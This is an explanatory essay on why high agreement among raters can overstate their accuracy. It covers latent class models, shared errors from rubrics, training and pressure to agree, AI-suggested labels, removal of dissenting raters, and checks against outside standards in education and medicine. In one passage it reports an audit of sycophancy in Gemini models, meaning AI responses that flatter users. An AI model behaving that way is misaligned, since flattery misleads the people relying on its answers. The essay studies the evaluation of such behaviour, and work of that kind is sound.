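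Lehner derived the method from three assumptions: every item has one correct category, raters choose independently, and higher accuracy brings higher expected agreement. He proved that these assumptions hold only if all raters are equally accurate on all items and every wrong category is equally likely. He thinks anyone who treats expert ratings as the truth because kappa is high implicitly makes the same assumptions, and he finds it "difficult to imagine a circumstance" in which they hold.

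Lehner therefore ran further simulations with raters of unequal accuracy, items of varying difficulty, and wrong answers that tended to fall next to the right one. Together, these changes raised agreement without raising accuracy. Raters who were right 60% of the time appeared to be right 64% of the time. The estimates for good systems became too low. When raters averaged 40% accuracy, a system that was right 90% of the time seemed to be right about 60% of the time. His settings imply that on the hardest items in that run, the average rater was more likely to choose a particular neighbouring category than the correct one.

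Lehner also warns against using the method for forecasts. Doctors diagnosing a patient observe signs of a disease that is already there, but doctors predicting the patient's recovery all extrapolate from the same present facts. If those facts are misleading, the predictions will all be wrong.

### When the same items mislead everyone

Suppose graders decide whether AI answers are correct, and 20% of the answers are misleading, which means wrong but convincing, or right but implausible. Each grader misjudges a misleading answer with probability 0.9 and is right about any other answer with probability 0.97. The graders work separately and never confer. Then

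agreement = 0.8 × (0.97² + 0.03²) + 0.2 × (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.92

accuracy = 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.80

A manager who sees 92% agreement and assumes conditional independence will conclude that each grader is about 96% accurate. The assumption is false here, even though no grader saw another's verdict, because one grader's mistake suggests that the answer is misleading and that the others have probably made the same mistake.

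| | Inferred under independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one grader | 96% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 99.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy of unanimous verdicts by three graders | Over 99.9% | 83% |

Majority voting raises accuracy on the ordinary answers from 97% to 99.7%. On the misleading ones it lowers accuracy from 10% to 3%, because the other graders usually outvote the rare one who sees the problem. As more graders are added, the panel's accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary answers and 0% on the misleading ones, which brings its overall accuracy toward 80%.

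Adding a third grader doesn't reveal the problem either. All three graders agree on 87.6% of the answers, exactly the rate expected from three independent graders with the inferred accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, the three pairwise agreement rates determine how often all three graders agree, so the three-way rate adds no information.

Weighting raters by their estimated skill can make matters worse. If one of the three graders is replaced by an expert who is right about 97% of all the answers, including the misleading ones, she agrees with each colleague on only 78% of the answers, while they still agree with each other on 92%. The three-rater calculation puts her accuracy at 80% and theirs at 96%, although the true figures are nearly the reverse.

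A weaker inference does survive differences in difficulty. For an item that each rater judges correctly with probability p,

accuracy − agreement = p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is never negative if p is at least 0.5. So if raters work separately and are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every item, their average accuracy is at least as high as their agreement, however much the items vary. Then 92% agreement would guarantee at least 92% accuracy, apart from sampling error. The guarantee fails in the example because of the misleading answers, and the graders' agreement can't show whether such answers are present.

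### What a latent class model measures

The inferred 96% is roughly how often the graders correctly report how an answer *looks*. They do this for 97% of the ordinary answers and 90% of the misleading ones, which averages 95.6% across all answers. A latent class model finds the hidden division of items that best explains the pattern of ratings. Here, that division is between answers that look right and answers that look wrong, and the model has no information showing that the manager wanted a different one.

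Spencer made this argument formally, extending a 1988 result by Uebersax. *Biometrics* published the later version, *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers*, in 2012. When a latent class model is used to evaluate a medical test, its hidden classes won't match the truth perfectly, so it places some healthy people in its "ill" class. The test usually comes out positive for these people, and the model counts those false alarms as correct results. Spencer proved that a simple latent class model will either understate both error rates or get them right if the test is informative about the model's classes and a person's true state has no further effect on the results once the model's class is given.

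He also checked the prediction against studies in which researchers knew the truth. One data set came from three hearing tests on 666 people. Pepe and Janes (2007) had analysed it both with a latent class model and against a reference standard in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*.

| Hearing test | False alarms, model | False alarms, reference | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, reference |
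|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

The model's estimates were too low for every error rate, and its false-alarm rates for the first two tests were only about a third of the true rates. Pepe and Janes had derived explicit formulas for the three-test case, and wrote that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

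Spencer's other example was a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates, who answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The researchers, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, had the university's records. For the first question, the latent class model estimated that 2.1% of people with a D or an F had failed to report it, but the records showed 26.2%. For the third, the figures were 1.2% and 25.0%. A graduate who has forgotten a bad grade, or prefers not to mention it, will probably deny it however the question is worded, so the three answers can agree and still be false. The model did much better on false reports of bad grades, which were rare, with all its estimates within a percentage point of the records.

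Latent class models can also overstate error rates. Spencer constructed a case in which his conditions fail and the model greatly overstates the false-alarm rate. He also points out that even when the model understates both error rates, it could overstate or understate the ratio of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals, because its estimate of how many defendants are guilty may also be wrong.

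One remedy is to include the dependence in the model. According to Spencer, Vacek did this in 1985 by allowing the errors of two tests to be correlated, and later researchers added terms for cases that are harder than others. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) examines such models, and Spencer cites it on how difficult it is to identify one in practice. Part of the difficulty is that three raters supply seven proportions and the basic model already has seven unknowns, so adding any measure of dependence leaves more unknowns than proportions. More raters supply more proportions, but models with different kinds of dependence can still fit nearly equally well.

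If the independence assumption is false, the model might fit the ratings poorly. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues evaluated goodness-of-fit tests for detecting this and found them unreliable. With three raters there is little to test, since the basic model has enough unknowns to reproduce almost any set of ratings.

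In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) criticize the Dawid-Skene model for failing to reproduce important features of real rating data. They add terms for each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. This should reduce the false confidence that comes from treating all items alike. But the model infers what they call "consensus categories", and a consensus can be wrong.

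### Radiologists compared with a reference and with each other

Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, measured agreement and accuracy on the same scans. Thirteen radiologists at an orthopaedic hospital in Milan separately read 417 knee MRI exams from a Stanford University data set. They decided whether each exam showed a torn anterior cruciate ligament and whether it showed a torn meniscus. The data set's own labels were the reference standard.

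The radiologists agreed on 82% of the decisions, the same as in the best case at the start of this section. Conditional independence would therefore imply 90% accuracy, but their accuracy against the reference was 81%. If they had been equally likely to be right about every scan, 81% accuracy would have produced only 69% agreement.

Cabitza and colleagues attribute the failure of independence to doctors making more mistakes on difficult scans. That is surely part of the reason, but the figures suggest there is another. If radiologists had been at least as likely to be right as wrong on every scan, agreement could not have exceeded accuracy. Agreement close to accuracy would then require radiologists to be either almost always right or right about half the time on nearly every scan. More plausibly, some scans had a majority answer that differed from the reference label, although the rounded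 averages can't prove this.

Cabitza and colleagues also scored each radiologist against the majority of the others, as an organisation without a reference standard might do. Average accuracy was then 87%, so the error rate appeared to be 13% instead of 19%. They describe the difference as not statistically significant (p = 0.68) and conclude that the majority can give good estimates when the raters are experts of similar background. This is hard to accept, because the 95% confidence intervals they report, 80–82% and 86–88%, don't overlap. Similar experts are also the most likely to share mistakes, as Cabitza and colleagues partly acknowledge by saying that raters with similar training can be expected to agree.

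Cabitza and colleagues also calculated how accurate the majority label should be if the radiologists' errors were independent. For panels of 1 to 11 radiologists, the calculation consistently overestimated the accuracy. But the calculated and true accuracies rose together as panels grew, with a correlation above 0.8, so the researchers recommend the calculation as an optimistic upper bound. By that estimate, they say, a data set needs at least seven ordinary doctors per scan to reach 95% accuracy, while the usual number is one to three.

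### Finding weak raters is easier than checking the panel

Wind's thesis seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that internal measures gave information comparable to direct measures of accuracy. Twenty trained raters each scored the same 365 essays from a pilot of Georgia's high school writing test, and a committee of six to eight experts gave each essay a reference score. Wind correlated measures of agreement and model fit with measures of accuracy across the 20 raters.

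The highest correlation, 0.939, is weaker evidence than it looks. The first of the two measures was how often a rater gave the same scores as the other raters, which ranged from 54% to 62%. For the second, Wind marked each score right or wrong by comparing it with the committee's, then counted how often a rater's right-or-wrong marks matched those of the other raters. Two raters who give an essay the same score are either both right or both wrong, so agreement on the scores automatically creates agreement on the marks. Wind denies that the correlation is a statistical artefact, but at least part of it must be. In the thesis, Rater 19 is the most accurate by the second measure and the least accurate by a separate Rasch measure.

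The second correlation is more convincing. Outfit, a Rasch statistic that rises when a rater's scores are erratic, had a correlation of −0.743 with the Rasch measure of accuracy against the expert committee. Wind calculated outfit from the raters' scores alone, yet raters with higher outfit tended to match the experts less often, and outfit accounted for about 55% of the differences in accuracy between raters. Raters' severity had no significant correlation with accuracy.

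A correlation across raters only compares them with one another. Wind's correlation of −0.743 would have been the same if every rater's accuracy had been one logit lower. An examination board could use this result to decide whom to retrain, but would still need the committee's scores to find out how accurate the panel was. Wind's accuracy measure also records only whether a score matches the committee's exactly, so it couldn't show whether the raters tended to score too generously or too harshly.

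### Asking raters to predict each other's answers

Even when most raters are wrong, their ratings may help identify the correct answer if they also predict how others will answer. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In the classic example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect most others to say yes too. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. The share of people who say no is therefore higher than the average prediction, so the method selects "no" even if the majority said yes.

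The same reasoning can work on AI answers that look right. Suppose 80% of such answers are right, and 97% of graders pass them. The other 20% are wrong but convincing, and 90% of graders still pass them. If the graders know these rates, each will predict a pass rate between 90% and 97%, depending on how likely they think the answer is to be right. When the answer is wrong, their average prediction by Bayes' rule is about 95.5%. The actual pass rate is 90%, so "fail" is surprisingly popular and the method correctly rejects the answer.

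The method requires raters to answer honestly and to share a roughly correct understanding of how people respond when each answer is true. Suppose instead that the graders have never noticed that errors can be convincing, and believe that only 3% of graders would pass a wrong answer. Their average prediction of the pass rate then falls to about 88%, because the few graders who failed the answer expected almost everyone else to fail it too. The actual pass rate of 90% is higher, so the method endorses the wrong answer. It can also endorse a false belief held by a small group if the others underestimate how many people hold it.

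The method also needs many graders. In the successful case, the predicted and actual pass rates differ by only five or six points, and with 100 graders, chance alone typically shifts the actual rate by three points. An organisation that pays three people to grade each answer can't measure a gap that small for a single answer.

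## Why do raters come to share the same errors?

Some shared errors come from the items being rated, as when a fluent AI answer misleads everyone who reads it. Others come from the organisation that runs the panel. It writes the rubric, recruits and trains the raters, decides what they see before they score, and chooses whom to keep. Each of these decisions can give the whole panel the same error, and many also raise agreement.

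### Rubrics

Raters who follow a rubric carefully will repeat any mistake in it. Suppose a rubric for AI answers awards one point for each source cited. Every careful rater will give four points to an answer that cites four sources, even if two of them are invented. Making the rubric more precise would raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

A gap in the rubric can have the same effect if raters fill it in the same way. If a rubric asks for separate scores for two qualities but does not explain how they differ, raters may score both from one overall impression. Something like this may have happened in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models. Five raters scored 73 responses for sycophancy and for refusal. A response can refuse a request and still flatter the user, but the raters'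 sycophancy scores correlated at 0.71 with their reversed refusal scores, so they treated refusing and not flattering as nearly the same thing. For an AI judge's scores of the same responses, the correlation was only 0.07.

The raters agreed poorly on how severe the sycophancy was (average kappa 0.21), so raters can apparently share a confusion even when their scores differ a lot. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the AI judge may have been wrong to treat the two qualities as unrelated, the correlations don't show that the rubric caused the overlap, and the human panel was not independent, according to the audit.

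### Recruitment

People with the same background tend to notice and overlook the same things. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) describes a 1982 experiment by Taylor, Livingston and Crocker in which graduate students read the academic file of a fictional student. English students later remembered more about the fictional student's languages and writing skills, while psychology students remembered more about research experience and mathematics. The experiment tested memory, but raters can only score what they noticed and remember. A panel of psychologists might agree well about a candidate and still all miss the same weakness in her writing.

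Recruiting raters of different ages and ethnic groups may not prevent shared errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed a sample of Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, about their attitudes to AI. A week later, 2,784 of them reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures than those who favoured automation, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor did. A panel of AI enthusiasts could therefore be demographically diverse and still miss the same errors. However, Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so a trait that accompanies scepticism, such as a habit of checking things, may explain part of the difference.

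### Training against rating errors

From the 1940s on, psychologists tried to correct the halo effect and leniency by describing these errors to raters and telling raters to avoid them. Ratings usually changed as intended: average marks fell, and each person's marks varied more from one quality to another. But Stamoulis (1990) reports in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* that only three studies of this training published before 1981 tested whether it made ratings more accurate, and none found an improvement.

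In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence compared three groups of undergraduates. One learned about rating errors, another spent 45 minutes discussing the job and what good, average and poor performance looks like, and a control group had no training. The researchers measured accuracy as the average distance between a rater's scores and target scores from an independent sample. The students who had learned about errors gave ratings with less leniency and less halo, which looked better by the usual standards, but their ratings were less accurate than those of the untrained students. The group that had discussed performance was more accurate than the error-trained group but no more accurate than the controls.

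Bernardin and Pence proposed that the training had taught raters a new habit of giving lower and more varied marks regardless of performance. Suppose an employee deserves 6, 6 and 5 out of 7 for three qualities. An untrained rater who gives 6, 6 and 6 is off by an average of 0.33 points. A trained rater who has learned not to bunch marks together might give 6, 4 and 3, which is off by an average of 1.33 points. Employers try to hire good workers and some of the bad ones leave, so high marks across the board may often be correct. Because everyone on the panel takes the same course, their marks all move in the same direction.

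Two other experiments also found no gain in accuracy from error training. In Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), 123 students rated videotapes of actors who followed scripts for two jobs, and experts' average ratings served as the true scores. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, and people who received both kinds of training were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training.

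Borman's result depends partly on how he measured accuracy. He used the correlation between ratings and true scores, which would not improve if training stopped a panel from scoring everybody one point too high. His choice of measure can't explain Bernardin and Pence's finding, because they measured distance from the targets. Pulakos used both kinds of measure and still found no benefit. In 1975 Borman had given 90 managers a short lecture on halo, and Stamoulis reports that their ratings then showed less halo but no clear trend in accuracy.

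The evidence that error training fails to raise accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. Either way, it's a mistake to judge ratings by how little halo they show. Pulakos cites Cooper's 1981 summary of four studies in which more halo went with slightly *higher* accuracy. Halo and accuracy shared a median of 8% of their variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28.

Training that teaches raters what good performance looks like has a better record, but it can also spread a shared error. In the version that Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, the trainer tells raters the "correct" score for each practice case, which comes from ratings by workers and supervisors. If those people overrate confident colleagues, the trainees will learn to do the same.

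### Discussion and pressure to agree

Some panels discuss an item before anyone records a score. This can help, because a rater who has spotted a mistake can point it out to the others, but it can also spread one rater's error to the whole panel. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and three raters privately give it 3, 3 and 5. Their average is 3.67, which is 0.67 points too high. If the rater who chose 5 is senior or persuasive and the others give way, all three record a 5, and the panel agrees perfectly on a score that is 2 points too high.

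Even when no one dominates, discussion makes the raters' errors more alike, so each extra rating adds less information. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, then k ratings are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. With five raters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.67, so the organisation pays for five opinions and gets fewer than two.

Raters can also reach agreement without talking. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* (Linacre, 2002) describes a common rule in performance assessments. Two judges rate each piece of work, and if they differ by more than one point, a third judge's rating replaces the more discrepant one. Judges who disagree too often must retrain and may lose their jobs, so they learn to give the score they expect the other judge to give. The final data contain no differences larger than one point.

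To show how this affects measurement, Linacre made up a data set in which ten judges rated seven works on a six-point scale and no two judges differed by more than one point on any work. The judges gave identical scores only 56% of the time, so their percent agreement would look unremarkable. But when he fitted a Rasch model, the scale stretched to about 40 logits, a distance that multiplies the odds of a higher score by roughly 10^17.

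The absurd result arises because the model estimates a greater distance between two works the less often judges differ widely about them. It assumes that each judge decided independently. When a rule keeps ten judges within a point of each other, the model treats their caution as extreme precision. Linacre points out that perfectly reliable judges would act like a single judge, and concludes that forcing agreement made the judges less independent and the measurements less valid.

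His data are invented and have no outside standard, so they show false precision but not which way the scores would be wrong. The pressure in his example also comes from a rule and the threat of dismissal. But judges who negotiated until they were within a point of each other would produce the same kind of data, and the model's results would be falsely precise in the same way.

Paying raters to match their colleagues creates a similar pressure. Suppose a grader is 90% sure that a polished answer is wrong, but expects four out of five colleagues to pass it. If she earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she has an 80% chance of the bonus if she passes the answer and a 20% chance if she fails it. Her confidence that the answer is wrong doesn't affect these odds. However, raters may not respond to money this predictably. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for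 good performance and found no consistent effect. The threat of losing the work may motivate raters more than a small bonus.

### Suggested labels

Showing every rater the same suggestion, whether it comes from a person or a machine, is probably the easiest way to give them all the same error. In a 1977 experiment by Cohen that Pulakos describes, people were told either that a woman was a waitress or that she was a librarian, then watched a video of her going about her day. They were better at remembering details that fitted that job than details that didn't. A note reading "probably correct" at the top of an AI answer could affect graders in the same way.

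Language models have made suggested labels easy to produce, and several recent experiments examine how seeing them affects people. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write and revise instructions for GPT-4o, which then labelled the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. All the participants saw the model's labels, and some also saw its explanations. At the end, each person labelled 50 tweets by hand. The eight who had used the explanations agreed with each other more than the other twelve did, with an average kappa of 0.333 compared with 0.193. *Prompting in the Dark* concludes that the explanations encouraged people to align with the model.

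Another of their results may point the same way. GPT-4o's labels from participants' first instructions matched 59% of the hand labels in the group with explanations and 51% in the other group. He and colleagues note that this gap existed before anyone had read an explanation. But participants made the hand labels at the end of the session, so a shift in the explanation group toward the model's way of labelling could explain part of the gap.

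The groups were small, and the comparison is not fully random because He and colleagues counted two people who made little or no use of the explanations with the group that had none. The task is also subjective, and participants' labels barely matched the data set's own labels, so there was no good standard for judging whether the explanations had made anyone less accurate.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 410 annotators. Groups of five assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed, even when annotators knew that the suggestions came from an AI system. For labels that all five annotators chose,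 the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

These annotators were not simply inattentive, since those who saw suggestions failed test questions about as often as those who didn't. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen test questions on which nearly all earlier annotators agreed, so the questions could check whether someone understood the task, but not whether a suggestion had swayed them on a doubtful quote. Unassisted majorities found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while majorities who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. There was no outside standard here either, so the assisted labels could in principle be the better ones. Schroeder and colleagues warn that suggestions automatically raise agreement between annotators, and that a researcher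 who treats this as a good sign has to be confident that the model is more correct than people are.

In the emissions task that Beck and colleagues used, which does have right answers, participants who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an AI error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Accepting a figure takes less effort than correcting it, so raters can all end up accepting the same wrong figure. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors are more systematic when annotators correct machine labels and more random when they work from scratch. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) uses the term "Rubber-Stamp Effect" for the tendency of people under time pressure to believe the AI system.

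Suggestions can also correct shared errors. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked texts in several languages for clues about the speaker, such as being vegetarian. In a set of cases chosen because of disagreements, the labels people had originally assigned were nearly always right, but in most categories they had missed many of the texts that deserved a label, often about half. A language model found some of these, including an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. As a precaution, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgements. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead gives people two conflicting AI outputs to choose between.

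Researchers can plant errors in advice to tell whether raters are learning from it or blindly copying it. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos on their own, then scored them again after seeing an AI judge's scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI scores by at least two points. An expert who moves toward one of these altered scores can't be learning from it. The researchers also calculated a separate consensus from the experts' unassisted scores, because AI feedback had influenced the adjudicated scores they would otherwise have used as the standard.

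### Removing raters who disagree

Organisations often remove unreliable raters or their ratings once the work is done. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers on language technology report their annotation, treats this filtering as quality control. It becomes dangerous when organisations take low agreement with other raters as the sign of unreliability.

Suppose ten raters pass or fail 100 AI answers. Seventy answers are sound, ten are obviously wrong, and twenty contain a subtle flaw, such as citing a real study that doesn't support the claim. All ten raters judge the sound and the obviously wrong answers correctly. Two raters check the studies and fail the twenty flawed answers, and the other eight pass them. The two who checked agree with their colleagues on an average of 82% of verdicts, and the other eight average 96%. A manager who drops every rater below 90%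 agreement will remove the only two who made no mistakes.

| | All ten raters | After removing the two dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two raters | 93% | 100% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.70 | 1 |
| Average accuracy of a rater | 84% | 80% |
| Flawed answers that at least one rater failed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The majority verdict is right on 80 answers in both cases, so a manager who looks only at majority verdicts sees no loss at first. But the filter removes the 8–2 split on every flawed answer, which was a clue in the original ratings. If the manager then hires replacements and applies the same rule, it will also remove any of them who check the studies.

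A milder version of this can happen even if no rater is dismissed. The separate consensus in *EduPanel* leaves out the highest and lowest of the twelve scores in each case. This protects the average from a careless rater, but if only one expert notices a serious fault, her score is likely to be left out.

Managers can fairly argue that most raters with low agreement are careless. In Wind's study of essay raters, those with the most erratic scores also tended to match the expert committee least often. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators failed 11.6% of the test questions, even though these were chosen to be easy. If a panel has many careless raters and few perceptive dissenters, dropping people with low agreement will usually raise average accuracy. But it will lower accuracy on answers that mislead most of the panel, because the accurate raters are then the ones who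 disagree.

The agreement rate alone can't distinguish careless raters from the two dissenters. A careless rater who departed from the majority on twenty answers at random would agree with the other eight raters 80% of the time, just as each dissenter does. But two such careless raters would depart from the majority on only about four of the same answers, while the two dissenters did so on the same twenty. The dissenters would also give the same verdicts if they saw the answers again a month later, and they could say which study fails to support which claim.

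Reference items can also help, provided that some contain the subtle flaw. Items with obvious answers will help identify careless raters, but they won't distinguish the eight raters who missed the flaw from the two who saw it. Test items chosen because nearly everyone agrees on them have the same weakness, since a mistake that most people make will look like the right answer.

Dissenters who are consistent and agree with each other may still be wrong, because two people can misread a rubric in the same way. To find out whether they are wrong, someone has to look up the studies behind the twenty disputed answers, and the manager can identify those answers only if the dissenters' ratings are still in the data.

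## What happened when panels in education and medicine were checked against a standard?

Comparisons with an outside standard have given very different results depending on the task. Looking at the direction of the raters' errors, as well as their number, helps to tell shared bias from individual differences.

### Short answers with a scoring guide

The best results come from a test that leaves little room for judgement. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, studied the listening section of TestDaF, a German-language test for foreign applicants to German universities. Candidates hear a recording and answer questions, such as when the library opens, with a word or short phrase. Raters score each answer 1 or 0 against a list of correct ones, and accept slight differences, for example in spelling.

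Nine experienced raters each scored the answers of 200 candidates to 15 questions, and an expert scored the same answers. The raters matched the expert on 92.8% of 25,758 scores, with individual rates between 92% and 95%. When only two scores are possible, two raters who each differ from the expert on about 7% of answers can differ from each other on at most about 14%, so the raters must also have agreed with each other on at least about 86% of answers on average.

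Eight of the nine raters were more severe than the expert, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The expert accepted 57% of the answers, while the raters accepted between 52% and 57%, with an average of about 54%. These figures imply that in roughly two out of three of the remaining errors, the rater rejected an answer the expert had accepted. This severity lowers the average candidate's score on a 15-question test by about 0.4 points.

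The standard was a single expert, so the apparent small, constant bias shared by all nine raters could arise because the expert was a little lenient, which would make the raters look severe. The expert ranked second most lenient of the ten, and anyone picked at random from ten similar raters has a one in five chance of being among the two most lenient. The expert had also co-written the raters' manual and trained the raters, so a mistake in the manual would probably affect the expert's ratings as well as theirs. Eckes acknowledges that a group of experts would have been more reliable.

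There is better evidence against a large bias on any single question. If all nine raters had misread the scoring guide for one question, the expert's scores for that question would have stood out, but this didn't happen for any question. The largest departures from the model's predictions came from individual raters and went in opposite directions. On question 3, the hardest to score accurately, Rater 4 accepted 92 of 196 answers when the model predicted about 120, while Rater 8 accepted 144 against a prediction of about 125. Comparing raters with each other can reveal differences like these.

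Even small differences between raters matter in TestDaF because only one person normally scores each candidate's answers, on the assumption that trained raters are nearly interchangeable. The most severe rater in the study accepted five percentage points fewer answers than the most lenient, which comes to 0.75 points on 15 questions.

### Essays

Raters match experts less often on essays, which require more judgement. In a 2018 editorial, Eckes introduced a study by Engelhard, Wang and Wind. Twenty trained raters scored 100 essays by American seventh-graders for ideas and for language, and three experts who had trained them set the reference scores. Individual raters matched the reference score exactly 55% to 70% of the time. They matched it more often for language (72%) than for ideas (54%), perhaps partly because the language scale had four points and the ideas scale had five.

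Engelhard and colleagues, like Wind in the study of Georgia essays, recorded only whether each score matched the experts' score, so their results can't show whether the panel was generous or harsh.

Accuracy depended more on the essay than on the rater. The standard deviation was 0.76 logits for how hard essays were to score accurately, but only 0.22 for how accurate raters were. Certain essays may have misled most of the panel in the same way, which would be a shared bias. The difference could also arise without a shared bias, if some essays were on the border between a 2 and a 3 and raters split between the two scores. Testing for a shared bias would require knowing the direction of each error.

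### Comparing one country's scorers with another's

Comparing several panels can reveal a bias that the members of one panel share, unless the other panels share it too. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) needs such a check because it compares the skills of 15-year-olds in different countries, and scorers in each country grade the open-ended answers of that country's students. If all of a country's scorers are slightly generous, its students will look more skilled than they are.

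The OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) details how well scorers within each country agreed. Four people scored the same sample of answers to each question, and analysts calculated how far the scores lay, on average, from the mean of the four for each answer, then multiplied by 100. If one scorer differs from the other three by a point on a fifth of the answers, the result is 7.5, which the OECD treats as high. The averages across all participants were 2.1 for mathematics, 4.4 for reading and 4.7 for science, so most panels agreed well.

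In reading, the index was 17.5 for Indonesia and zero for Albania, where the four scorers agreed on every answer in the sample. Their agreement is not a reason to trust the Albanian scores more.

To check for joint leniency, the people who wrote the questions also wrote sample answers and decided the correct score for each. National centres translated these "control scripts" and put them into an online scoring system, where they looked like real students' answers. This allowed a direct comparison with an outside standard, but there were too few scripts. The six problem-solving questions had only 49 between them, and some reading questions had two or three each.

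If a country's scorers wrongly gave credit to one answer in twenty, they would probably make this mistake on two or three of the 49 scripts. That count is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 15%. Having more people score the same scripts wouldn't help much if they all made the mistake on the same ones. The OECD decided that it had too little material for a robust analysis, although national centres could still use the scripts to decide which scorers to retrain.

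The analysts then tried an indirect method. If students in one country do unusually well on open-ended questions compared with the rest of the test, generous scoring is one possible reason. They sorted students from all countries into 100 groups by their achievement on the other questions, then compared each country's students with the international average for the same group.

The analysts found that students in low-achieving countries did relatively well on the open-ended questions and students in high-achieving countries did relatively badly. In mathematics, the share of very weak students in a country accounted for 77% of the variation in this gap, and for 94% when seven Asian economies were left out. The OECD considered whether scorers in weak countries were generous or scorers in strong countries were severe. It preferred the explanation that weak countries had done so much worse on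 the other questions, and could not conclude that scoring was biased in any particular place.

This result is inconclusive about whether the scorers were biased. The close fit in mathematics makes large national biases unrelated to achievement unlikely. But if scorers in low-achieving countries were more generous, the analysis would attribute the effect to their students' low achievement. Correcting such a bias would widen the gaps between countries, though the OECD thinks it would not change the general ranking. A bias shared by scorers in every country would cancel out of the comparison.

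### Drift between years

Panels in different years can also apply different standards. PISA reuses some questions, and the OECD compared how much scorers disagreed on 41 of them in 2009 and 2012. Its disagreement index changed significantly for only three. Scorers therefore agreed with each other about as well in both years, but they may have applied a different standard in each. To find out, current scorers would have to rescore old work, as some testing programmes routinely do.

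A study of prostate biopsies shows how large this kind of drift can be. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by tissue patterns numbered from 1 to 5 in order of aggressiveness. They add the number for the most widespread pattern to the number for the rest of the tissue to get a Gleason score between 2 and 10. *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues, 2005) compared old and new scores for the same slides.

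The slides came from 1,858 Connecticut men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. According to Urology Times, an experienced pathologist who had worked extensively with Gleason, after whom the score is named, re-read them in 2004 and 2005. UConn Health reports that the pathologist did not know the original scores. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, and the scores of 55% of the specimens went up.

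The tissue was the same, so changes in the disease or in biopsy methods cannot explain this increase. Agreement among the pathologists within either period would not have revealed the increase.

The shift made survival appear to improve, even though the same men had died at the same times. After adjusting for Gleason score, Albertsen and colleagues calculated 2.08 prostate cancer deaths per 100 person-years with the old readings and 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent drop of 28%.

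Suppose, for example, that three men with a score of 6 have risks of death of 10%, 10% and 40%, and two men with a score of 7 have risks of 50% and 60%. If a pathologist moves the man with a 40% risk from 6 to 7, the average risk falls from 20% to 10% among the 6s and from 55% to 50% among the 7s. Researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

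Whether the later scores are biased depends on which version of the scale is the standard. The re-reading was 0.85 points too high when measured against the grading of the early 1990s. Albertsen said in Urology Times' *Decade-long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions* that "the yardstick has changed", much as inflation changes the value of a dollar. He therefore advised anyone comparing new patients with earlier ones to have the old slides re-read.

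There is good evidence that the criterion changed. Albertsen told UConn Health that pathologists almost never used pattern 1 any more and rarely used pattern 2. If they now call the mildest cancers 3 + 3, a score of 6 is effectively the bottom of the scale. Urologists had also noticed that they rarely saw scores from 2 to 5, which suggests that the profession had changed how it graded. But if only one pathologist re-read the slides, as Urology Times describes, part of the 0.85-point difference could be due to that person's own severity.

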